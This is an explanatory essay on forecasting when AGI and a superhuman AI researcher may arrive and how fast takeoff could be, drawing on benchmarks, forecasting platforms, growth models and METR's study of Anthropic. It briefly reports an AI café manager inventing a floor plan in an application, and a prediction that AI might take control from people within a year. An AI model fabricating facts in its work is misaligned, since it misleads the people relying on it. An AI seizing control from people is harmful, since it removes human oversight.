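ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides better evidence. It describes a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the games. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people.

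Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes. How a model stores what it has learned can evidently matter a great deal. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games in its test are small, with fixed rules and definite goals. AI can now learn some unfamiliar tasks efficiently, but nobody has shown that a model can learn a job over several months as a new employee does.

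### Work that is hard to check

Training works less well when success is slow to appear or hard to judge, as it is for many of a manager's decisions. Wiblin collected results on this kind of "messy" work up to July 2026:

| Test | AI's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier | Over $60,000 for a good human player, by the designers' estimate |
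| A month of office work with thousands of disorganised files | Best model completed everything in about 3% of tasks | None given |
| Real café in Stockholm | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months | Most new cafés fail within a few years |
| Real shop in San Francisco | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months | None given |

The AI managers could handle much of the daily work, including hiring staff and applying for permits, but they did badly at long-term strategy. The café's manager also made up a floor plan for one of its applications. Wiblin describes the change from earlier years as one from "catastrophic failure to mere failure".

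These results rule out a claim that AI could do all such work in mid-2026. They don't show whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on checkable work, because there is no common scale for comparing progress on the two. A lot depends on how much training on checkable tasks improves a model at everything else. Wiblin says the companies may know this from their own experiments but have not published it.

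People learn to manage businesses from slow and unclear feedback, so such work must be learnable, but they need far fewer examples than current AI does. If researchers can't close that gap, AI could prove theorems and write software at a superhuman level and still fall short of LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A forecaster should therefore give AGI a lower chance of arriving than a capability that a computer can test.

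### Shortages of chips, power and data

AI companies have increased their computing power partly by buying chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, games consoles and other products. Wiblin expects AI to use a huge fraction of the world's chip and memory production by 2030, after which this source of growth will run out. He says the world's available computing power for AI triples each year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20%.

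A tenfold increase in computing power takes about two years if it triples annually, and nearly 13 years if it grows by 20% a year. Better chips would shorten the 13 years. Electricity shortages also cause delays, because power stations take years to build. A shortage can postpone a capability by a decade, but it prevents arrival only if the capability needs more than the world can ever supply. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't inherently need large amounts of electricity.

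If LeCun is right that large models already train on nearly all public text, companies can't repeat the past decade's growth in training data. They can still produce new data by having models attempt problems with checkable answers. Such data helps least with the messy work that AI does worst, so the shortage of data and the difficulty of checking results are partly the same obstacle.

### A deliberate halt

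People could also decide not to build a capability. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis have said they want the world to be able to coordinate a pause if necessary. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development. LeCun opposes a slowdown. He told an audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually and that, with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jet aircraft, 박 reports.

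A five-year pause would delay AGI by about five years, or less if other research that helps to build it continued. To prevent AGI before 2100, a halt would have to last for decades and cover everyone able to build it, including governments that might gain by breaking the agreement. Enforcement would become harder as better chips and methods enabled more people to build it.

Technical progress makes the other blockers less likely, but it could make a halt more likely, because governments have more reason to stop a technology that appears close and dangerous. A forecaster who raises their estimate of the chance of AGI after every impressive result should check whether the chance of a halt has also risen.

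### Giving "never" some weight, but not too much

A forecaster who sets the chance of arrival at 100% can't lower it if the capability fails to appear. Someone who accepts LEAP's conditional dates and is certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 gives it a 75% chance of arriving by 2065. If it hasn't arrived by then, this person must still be certain that it will come before 2100. Someone who accepted the same dates but started with an 80% chance of arrival would now lower that chance to 50%.

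A question about dates can allow for "never" by leaving its upper end open. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) does this, and its forecasters gave a 7.3% probability to the range after January 2070, which includes both later dates and "never". Their median was December 2035. The question requires the AI system to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so Alpöge's collaboration with Claude may not count.

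The opposite mistake is to multiply the probabilities of overcoming many obstacles as if they were independent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of necessary steps to get a 0.4% chance of arrival by that date. A reader objected that some steps are strongly correlated, such as cheaper running costs for AGI and mass production of chips. The authors agreed but said they had already allowed for this by estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. They gave chip production a 46% chance, which would have been much lower without that assumption.

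The method is sound but hard to apply, because success at one step should change the forecaster's estimate for the next by more than most people expect. Suppose there are five obstacles, and researchers have a 70% chance of overcoming each, averaged over two scenarios. There is a 60% chance that AI research stays productive, in which case they have a 95% chance of overcoming each obstacle. If it doesn't, they have a 32.5% chance of overcoming each.

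| Obstacle | Chance if treated as independent | Chance once researchers have overcome the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70% |
| Second | 70% | 83% |
| Third | 70% | 90% |
| Fourth | 70% | 93% |
| Fifth | 70% | 94% |
| All five | 17% | 47% |

The chance of overcoming all the obstacles is almost three times the product of their individual chances, even though each obstacle looks equally serious on its own. A step also doesn't belong on the list of requirements if AI can arrive without it, as useful programming agents did in 2025.

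Optimists can also mistakenly treat routes to AGI as independent. If three independent routes each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78%. But suppose all three depend on the same discovery, which has a 50% chance of being made, and each then has an independent 80% chance of working. Each route still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 50%.

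It is safer to use a few broad causes of failure, each conditional on avoiding the ones before. For AGI before 2100, a forecaster might reason as follows, with invented numbers:

1. There is a 90% chance that some route is technically within reach by then, after allowing for shortages.
2. If so, there is a 92% chance that no halt lasts long enough to prevent it.
3. If there is no such halt, there is a 97% chance that no war or other catastrophe prevents it.

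The product is 80%. The forecaster can then write down what would change each number. For example, models that steadily improve at a new job over several months would raise the first, and an enforceable treaty with no end date would lower the second.

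## Estimating when it will arrive

After estimating the chance that a capability will arrive, a forecaster still has to spread that chance over dates. The simplest way is to choose a measurement, decide what level would amount to having the capability, and estimate when the current trend would reach it.

### Extending a trend to a target

If a measurement doubles every D months, it reaches the target after t months:

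t = D × log₂(target ÷ current level)

Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so their time horizon is about 40 hours. If the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, the horizon has to grow fiftyfold, which takes 5.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 50). At the latest reported doubling time of 3.6 months, that would take about 20 months, until the summer of 2028. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would take about 40 months, until early 2030.

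To turn these dates into a distribution, a forecaster can give each input several possible values, with a probability for each. Suppose the capability is automating AI research. A system that can do month-long tasks might be enough, since thousands of copies could work at once. Or the work might need a system that can carry through a project that would take one person ten years. With invented probabilities, the waiting times from November 2026 are:

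| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months (25%) | Every 5 months (50%) | Every 7 months (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours, a working month (25%) | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours, a working year (50%) | 20 months | 28 months | 40 months |
| 20,000 hours, ten working years (25%) | 32 months | 45 months | 63 months |

If the target and the doubling time are independent, the probability of each waiting time is the product of the percentages for its row and column. Adding these probabilities gives a 25% chance of arrival within 14 months, 62.5% within 28 months and 81% within 40 months. If a forecaster also sees a 20% chance that no time horizon would be enough, they have to multiply these figures by 0.8, which gives 20%, 50% and 65%.

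Uncertainty about the target matters more here than uncertainty about the trend. The earliest and latest dates are about 20 months apart if the target is fixed at 2,000 hours, and 35 months apart if the doubling time is fixed at five months. New measurements should also narrow the range of doubling times within a year or so, but no measurement can show in advance which horizon is long enough to automate research.

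Forecasters therefore set the target largely by judgement. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

The arrival date also depends on the success rate required. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Raising the 80% horizon to the current 50% horizon would take at least 2.4 more doublings, or more than eight months even at the fast pace.

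Wiblin points out that AI might pass every coding target, whatever horizon is chosen, and still be unable to run a research programme. Writing software is only one part of AI research, and AI's progress on the other, messier parts could lag behind by many years.

### A measure with a clearer target

The AI Futures Project no longer relies on time horizons alone. Its August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The forecast estimates when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

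An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method assumes uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

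Changing the target now makes little difference, but changing the starting level makes a lot:

| Current uplift | Uplift at the target | Time to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 32 | 25 months |
| 4 | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.04 | 20 | 44 months |

The figure of 4 is the average from Anthropic's survey of its own staff in April 2026, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the range from a METR study, and METR thinks the study's results were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Researchers can reduce this large uncertainty with better experiments, but they can't do the same for the uncertainty about what time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder.

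The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The project's third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, so one can guess how much revenue the company would have when it reaches an Automated Coder and extend the trend to that point. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave him roughly the same date, and took this as some reason for more confidence. It is only a weak reason, because he guessed the inputs to all three methods and all three feed into the same model of how fast AI improves.

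A model can also be wrong in ways that its inputs don't cover. When the AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025, the new version put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, allows for such errors by making his own forecast less certain than the model's. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

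### Biological anchors

Before there were useful trends in what AI agents could do, forecasters extended trends in computing power. The most influential attempt was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI, in the definition that Sarma and colleagues trace to the philanthropic researcher Holden Karnofsky, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cotra's method had four steps:

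1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody had built one, so Cotra used comparisons with biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. In between were estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra divided her probability among these "anchors".
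2. Lower the requirement each year, because better methods get the same result from less computation.
3. Estimate how much computation a developer could afford each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
4. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that a developer could afford by then.

The median estimate was around 2050. In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a narrower system that could automate AI research would be enough to lead to the other advances.

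This calculation uses the trend formula again, with operations in place of hours, and the target is again the weakest part. If the computation developers can afford, adjusted for better methods, triples every year, each factor of ten takes 2.1 years, and the lowest and highest anchors give dates 36 years apart. If it grew fivefold a year, the dates would still be 24 years apart.

The method broke a vague question into numbers that people could dispute one at a time. Its weakness is that it assumes the amount of computation largely determines what a system can do, which was easier to defend when companies improved their models mainly by making them larger. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls this idea "increasingly fraught", although the AI Futures Model still uses a version of it. The project now shows its results on the ECI scale by default. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that forecasting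 models based on computing power generally had central estimates in the 2030s.

### What prediction platforms add

A survey is out of date soon after it closes, while people on a forecasting site can change their answers whenever there is news. About 1,900 forecasters have answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Barnett (2020) wrote. The combined estimate was October 2033 in October 2025, and by late 2026 it had moved three and a half years earlier, to 15 April 2030. Earlier in 2026, Metaculus had shown a median of November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

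A forecasting site like Metaculus can combine the knowledge of many people, some of whom have good records on other questions. But its forecasters read the same evidence as everyone else, so their estimate isn't an independent check on other forecasts. For example, Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the main factors affecting its estimate, so a move towards the project's dates is partly a result of that update.

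The forecast date also depends on the rules for settling the question. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car. It doesn't have to be on sale, be cheap to run or do anyone's job. Apart from the robot task, these are short tests with clear results, and AI has improved fastest on that kind of work. A system could pass all the tests and still run a café as badly as the one in Stockholm did, so the date should be earlier than the date forecast for AI that can do most people's work.

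The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about whether an AI system that meets Metaculus' conditions will be general enough to call AGI. The market's creator will decide once a system has met them. Traders put the chance that it won't be general enough at 76%, but only seven people had traded, so the number means little. The creator's worry is still reasonable, because a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself might meet the conditions.

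A question's rules can also delay the forecast date. Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot. Its median went from August 2027 in October 2025 to September 2027 some months into 2026, while the median for the harder question moved three years earlier. A likely explanation is that somebody has to run the exact tests named in the easier question and announce the result, and better AI doesn't make that happen sooner.

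### The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved the AI Futures Project's forecast dates much earlier. All the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. They give top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

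In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in the group, with a 50% chance of SAR arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, which the next section examines. Lifland and colleagues conclude from it that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

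They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate uplift; also leaves out further speed-up |
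| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Leaves out further speed-up |
| Extend the growth in the extra uplift that each ECI point brings | December 2027 if staff reports of uplift are accurate, July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago | Depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone is enough for runaway progress |
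| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 | Relies on simulations that the model had treated as very unlikely |

The last method runs the model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs and discards the runs that don't match the observed speed-up. The forecast is the date of SAR in the remaining runs. It is earlier than the straight-line dates for two reasons. In the remaining runs, AI usually has better research taste already, about equal to a median human researcher's in September 2026. The model also includes the further speed-up that comes as AI takes over more of the work.

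The February date deserves the least trust. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs would survive the filter. Those rare runs may describe the real world, but an outcome that the model made very unlikely could also be a sign that the model has a mistake in it. The surviving runs may then match November's speed-up for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake, but they call their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because the speed-up was growing more slowly by then than in most of the runs they had kept.

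The other dates fall between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they are not independent evidence, because nearly all the methods depend on Anthropic's own figures or on METR's study of Anthropic. If the company's staff misjudge how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

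Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz thinks some people are treating a serious possibility as the expected outcome, but would be surprised if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, unless someone had slowed development. Mowshowitz also reports that Patel, who in December 2025 expected human-level AI in one to two decades, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

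Readers who want to know what will actually happen have to adjust the forecast, which assumes no slowdown, for the chance that one occurs. Suppose there is a 60% chance of SAR in 2027 if nobody slows development, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 25% chance that somebody does. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. SAR in 2027 goes from likely to slightly less likely than not, with no change in views about the technology. The project itself was unclear about this assumption until August, when it found that its forecasters had been making different assumptions about slowdowns.

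### Why other forecasts are decades later

These dates are more than twenty years earlier than LEAP's median for AGI:

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
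| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | "Imaginable" in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
| Metaculus | Late 2026 | One system passes four tests | April 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | Median of 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050 |

Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different events. An SAR only has to do AI research, while LEAP's AGI has to cover every mainly non-physical occupation. Wiblin says nobody knows how broad an AI system's skills must be before it can improve AI without people. If a narrow set is enough, an SAR could arrive long before AI can do a lawyer's or a manager's work.

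This explanation doesn't work for TED-AI, which would easily outperform the professionals in LEAP's definition. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039.

LEAP's rules on availability, cost and agreement among panellists explain some of the difference. A company might keep TED-AI for its own research, or run it at a cost few customers would pay, and panellists might argue for a year or two about whether it had met the standard in every occupation. LEAP also doesn't ask its panellists to assume that nobody slows development. Together, these factors could plausibly add several years, or more if governments imposed a long halt, but they can't easily explain two decades.

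The survey's date also matters, because some of LEAP's panellists would probably give earlier dates now. They answered in April and May 2026, months before Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and before METR's study of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their dates by a year or more in under three months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

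Another LEAP answer suggests that its experts expected progress to slow down. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. Medians of separate questions need not be exactly consistent, and panellists may have allowed for METR changing or dropping its test. Still, three more years is a long time to allow for little more than one further doubling. Claude Mythos Preview came close to the forecast for the end of 2026 while the survey was still open, reaching 3 hours 6 minutes.

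The two groups may also treat feedback differently. The AI Futures Model includes the extra progress that comes when AI does more of the research, which shortens the later stages most. LEAP's panellists could allow for this, but the question didn't require them to. The next section examines how strong the effect is likely to be.

That leaves the weight that Lifland and colleagues give to one report about one company. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic had a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the simple extrapolations give dates near the end of 2027, about 13 months after the update. At twice the old pace, 13 months brings as much progress as 26 months used to. The same distance would take longer at a slower pace:

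| Pace compared with the historical rate | Time to cover 26 months of old progress | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 months | Summer 2027 |
| 2 times | 13 months | December 2027 |
| 1.3 times | 20 months | July 2028 |
| No speed-up | 26 months | January 2029 |

Someone who rejected METR's estimate completely, but accepted everything else, would move the forecast back by only about a year. To push the date to 2050 at the historical pace, the remaining distance would have to be about eleven times as long. The speed of progress today therefore accounts for little of the disagreement between early and late forecasters. They disagree mostly about how far today's systems are from the target, and in particular about whether skill at software and mathematics will carry over to work that is hard to check.

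Forecasters who expect fast progress in coding to carry over to messier work can reasonably put most of their probability on dates before the mid-2030s. Those who don't expect this need later dates, but they can no longer justify them by citing slow progress in coding. They need evidence about messy work, such as how quickly AI managers improve at running real shops, and very little of that evidence exists so far.

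## Estimating how fast capabilities will rise when AI does AI research

When AI systems can do much of the work of AI researchers, they can help build better systems, which can then do more of the work. Capabilities might rise from the level of a good researcher to far beyond any human within months. Or each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so that progress speeds up a little and then steadies. Forecasting how long takeoff will last requires choosing its start and end points, then estimating how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement.

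### Start and end points

| Definition | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
| Christiano | World output starts a four-year doubling | World output first doubles in a single year |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% of them |
| Gan | Automated Coder | TED-AI |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the first definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses an earlier starting point, because Davidson thought people disagreed most about how long it would take to get from AI with a huge economic effect to human-level AI. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably reorganise their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority, so the definition counts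 tasks that AI could do, even if firms don't yet use it for them. Christiano's definition measures output, so it also depends on how fast AI spreads through the economy.

The same forecast can be slow or fast depending on how takeoff is defined. Davidson's median forecast was three years for AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, followed by less than a year from AGI to superintelligence. Davidson defines takeoff as the first period, and Bostrom defines it as the second.

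### Gradual progress can still be quick

In debates published in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether capabilities would rise gradually or jump. Christiano argued that companies compete to make every profitable improvement, so a slightly worse version of any powerful system should come first and already be changing the economy. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from modestly useful to far beyond human ability with little warning. He also thought regulators could keep useful early products, such as self-driving cars, out of use until it was too late for them to matter.

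AI capabilities can rise without jumps and still finish rising quickly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an 18-month takeoff in which computing power doubles every six months and AI makes research steadily more productive. By the end, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. Capability takes about 15 months to rise halfway and only about three to rise the rest. Extending the first 15 months in a straight line would give a takeoff of 30 months. Gan took the 18 months from an AI Futures Project scenario, and the halfway point depends on how one scales capability, but any process that speeds up as it goes will take less time over its second half than its first.

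Christiano's own view shows that gradual progress can still be fast. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, and that AI might take control from people within 6 to 12 months.

### When better AI speeds up its own improvement

A short formula shows what has to be true for progress to keep accelerating. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of each chip. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the computing power available for experiments. Then:

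growth rate of A = c × L^λ × K^(1−λ) × A^(−β)

The number c is a constant. λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour alone raises the growth rate by 41%, and so does doubling the computing power alone. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces 29% slower growth once the software is twice as good.

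If people do all the research, and their number and computing power stay fixed, only A changes. Growth then slows with every improvement, because the researchers have already found the easier ideas. In practice, companies have kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Now suppose that AI does the research. When the software becomes twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research work, so L grows in proportion to A. With K still fixed, the formula becomes:

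growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Better software now adds labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ with each doubling, but it also uses up ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI is doing all the work. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes a year, the three cases look like this:

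| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| All ten, a thousandfold improvement | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

If the first column continued forever, the software would become infinitely good after 7.7 years. Real software can't, so the formula can only describe the period before progress gets close to some limit. Acceleration can also be slight. If λ exceeded β by only 0.02, each doubling would take 1.4% less time than the last, and nobody would notice the acceleration for years.

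Progress can also become much faster without continuing to accelerate. In the last column, where β is 0.7, suppose experiment compute doubles every year. If the number of human researchers doubles every two years, software progress settles at about 1.1 doublings a year. If AI supplies the labour, it settles at 2.5. Ruling out runaway growth therefore doesn't show that automating research would change little.

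### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson estimated how long takeoff would last by working out how much more "effective compute" it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, then dividing that gap by how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the software, so it rises when companies spend more, when chips get cheaper or when methods improve.

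Davidson's best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, though anything from 10 to 100 million seemed plausible. Evidence from biology and existing AI systems narrowed the range only weakly. In a simple version of the model without any help from AI, effective compute roughly triples each year, so it takes about eight years to grow by a factor of 10,000. Modeling human investment more carefully raised this to about 12 years, and letting AI automate part of the research then cut it to about five.

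Running the model many times with different inputs gave a median of about three years. One reason for the drop is that runs in which AGI is fairly easy to train can't have a large distance to cover. In those runs, companies may also still be using a small share of the world's chips, so they can cross much of the distance by buying more. Early AGI and a fast takeoff therefore tend to occur together in this model.

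Davidson then adjusted the results by judgement, to allow for sudden jumps and for delays in training and using new systems:

| Chance that takeoff is at least this short | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

The figures for research tasks are longer because they are measured from an earlier starting point. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI would probably be doing most AI research by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks.

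These probabilities date from before anyone could measure how much AI speeds up research. The model's median date for AGI was 2043, which was early for a 2023 forecast. Its lasting contribution was to treat takeoff as a process that starts well before AGI and can be shortened by partly automated research.

### Estimates of the feedback in 2026

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) uses recent data to investigate whether AI research would accelerate indefinitely with a fixed number of chips and people. The paper distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks with each unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for the acceleration to continue, because millions of cheap copies of a mediocre model can't replace an outstanding researcher, and a model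 that can do every task adds little if a company can afford to run only a few copies.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when researchers double their total effort so far. When the return is above one, each round of progress adds more than enough research effort to produce the next. For efficiency, if AI does twice as much research with the same chips whenever A doubles, the return is λ/β, so it is above one when λ exceeds β.

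| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Return for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The estimate for efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49% of the draws led to runaway growth. That share was 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress in efficiency and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

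The model also assumes that all computing power goes to running AI researchers and none to experiments. A shortage of computing power for experiments would lower the probability of runaway growth below 49%.

Naam (2026) was much more sceptical in September, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, that puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, below the bottom of Tadepalli's interval for efficiency, though the two use different models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Naam still expected AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. Part of Naam's argument was that there was no sign of acceleration, but that was six weeks before METR's study of Anthropic appeared.

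### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

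The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. METR included models that Anthropic never released, dating each by when most Anthropic employees could use it.

| Evidence | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
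| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise METR |

The 95% interval allows for errors in the models' scores but not for the choice of models or method, so the second row gives a better idea of the uncertainty. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 might be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Progress at Anthropic was also fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

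The overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks and draws partly on evidence that METR could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. AI's share matters more to a forecast of takeoff than the doubling does, because a speed-up from another cause wouldn't reinforce itself. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of the doubling is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.74-fold, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred.

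*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview may instead have scored highly because Anthropic used more computing power than its usual trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, because one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

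Readers can't check the most important steps because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

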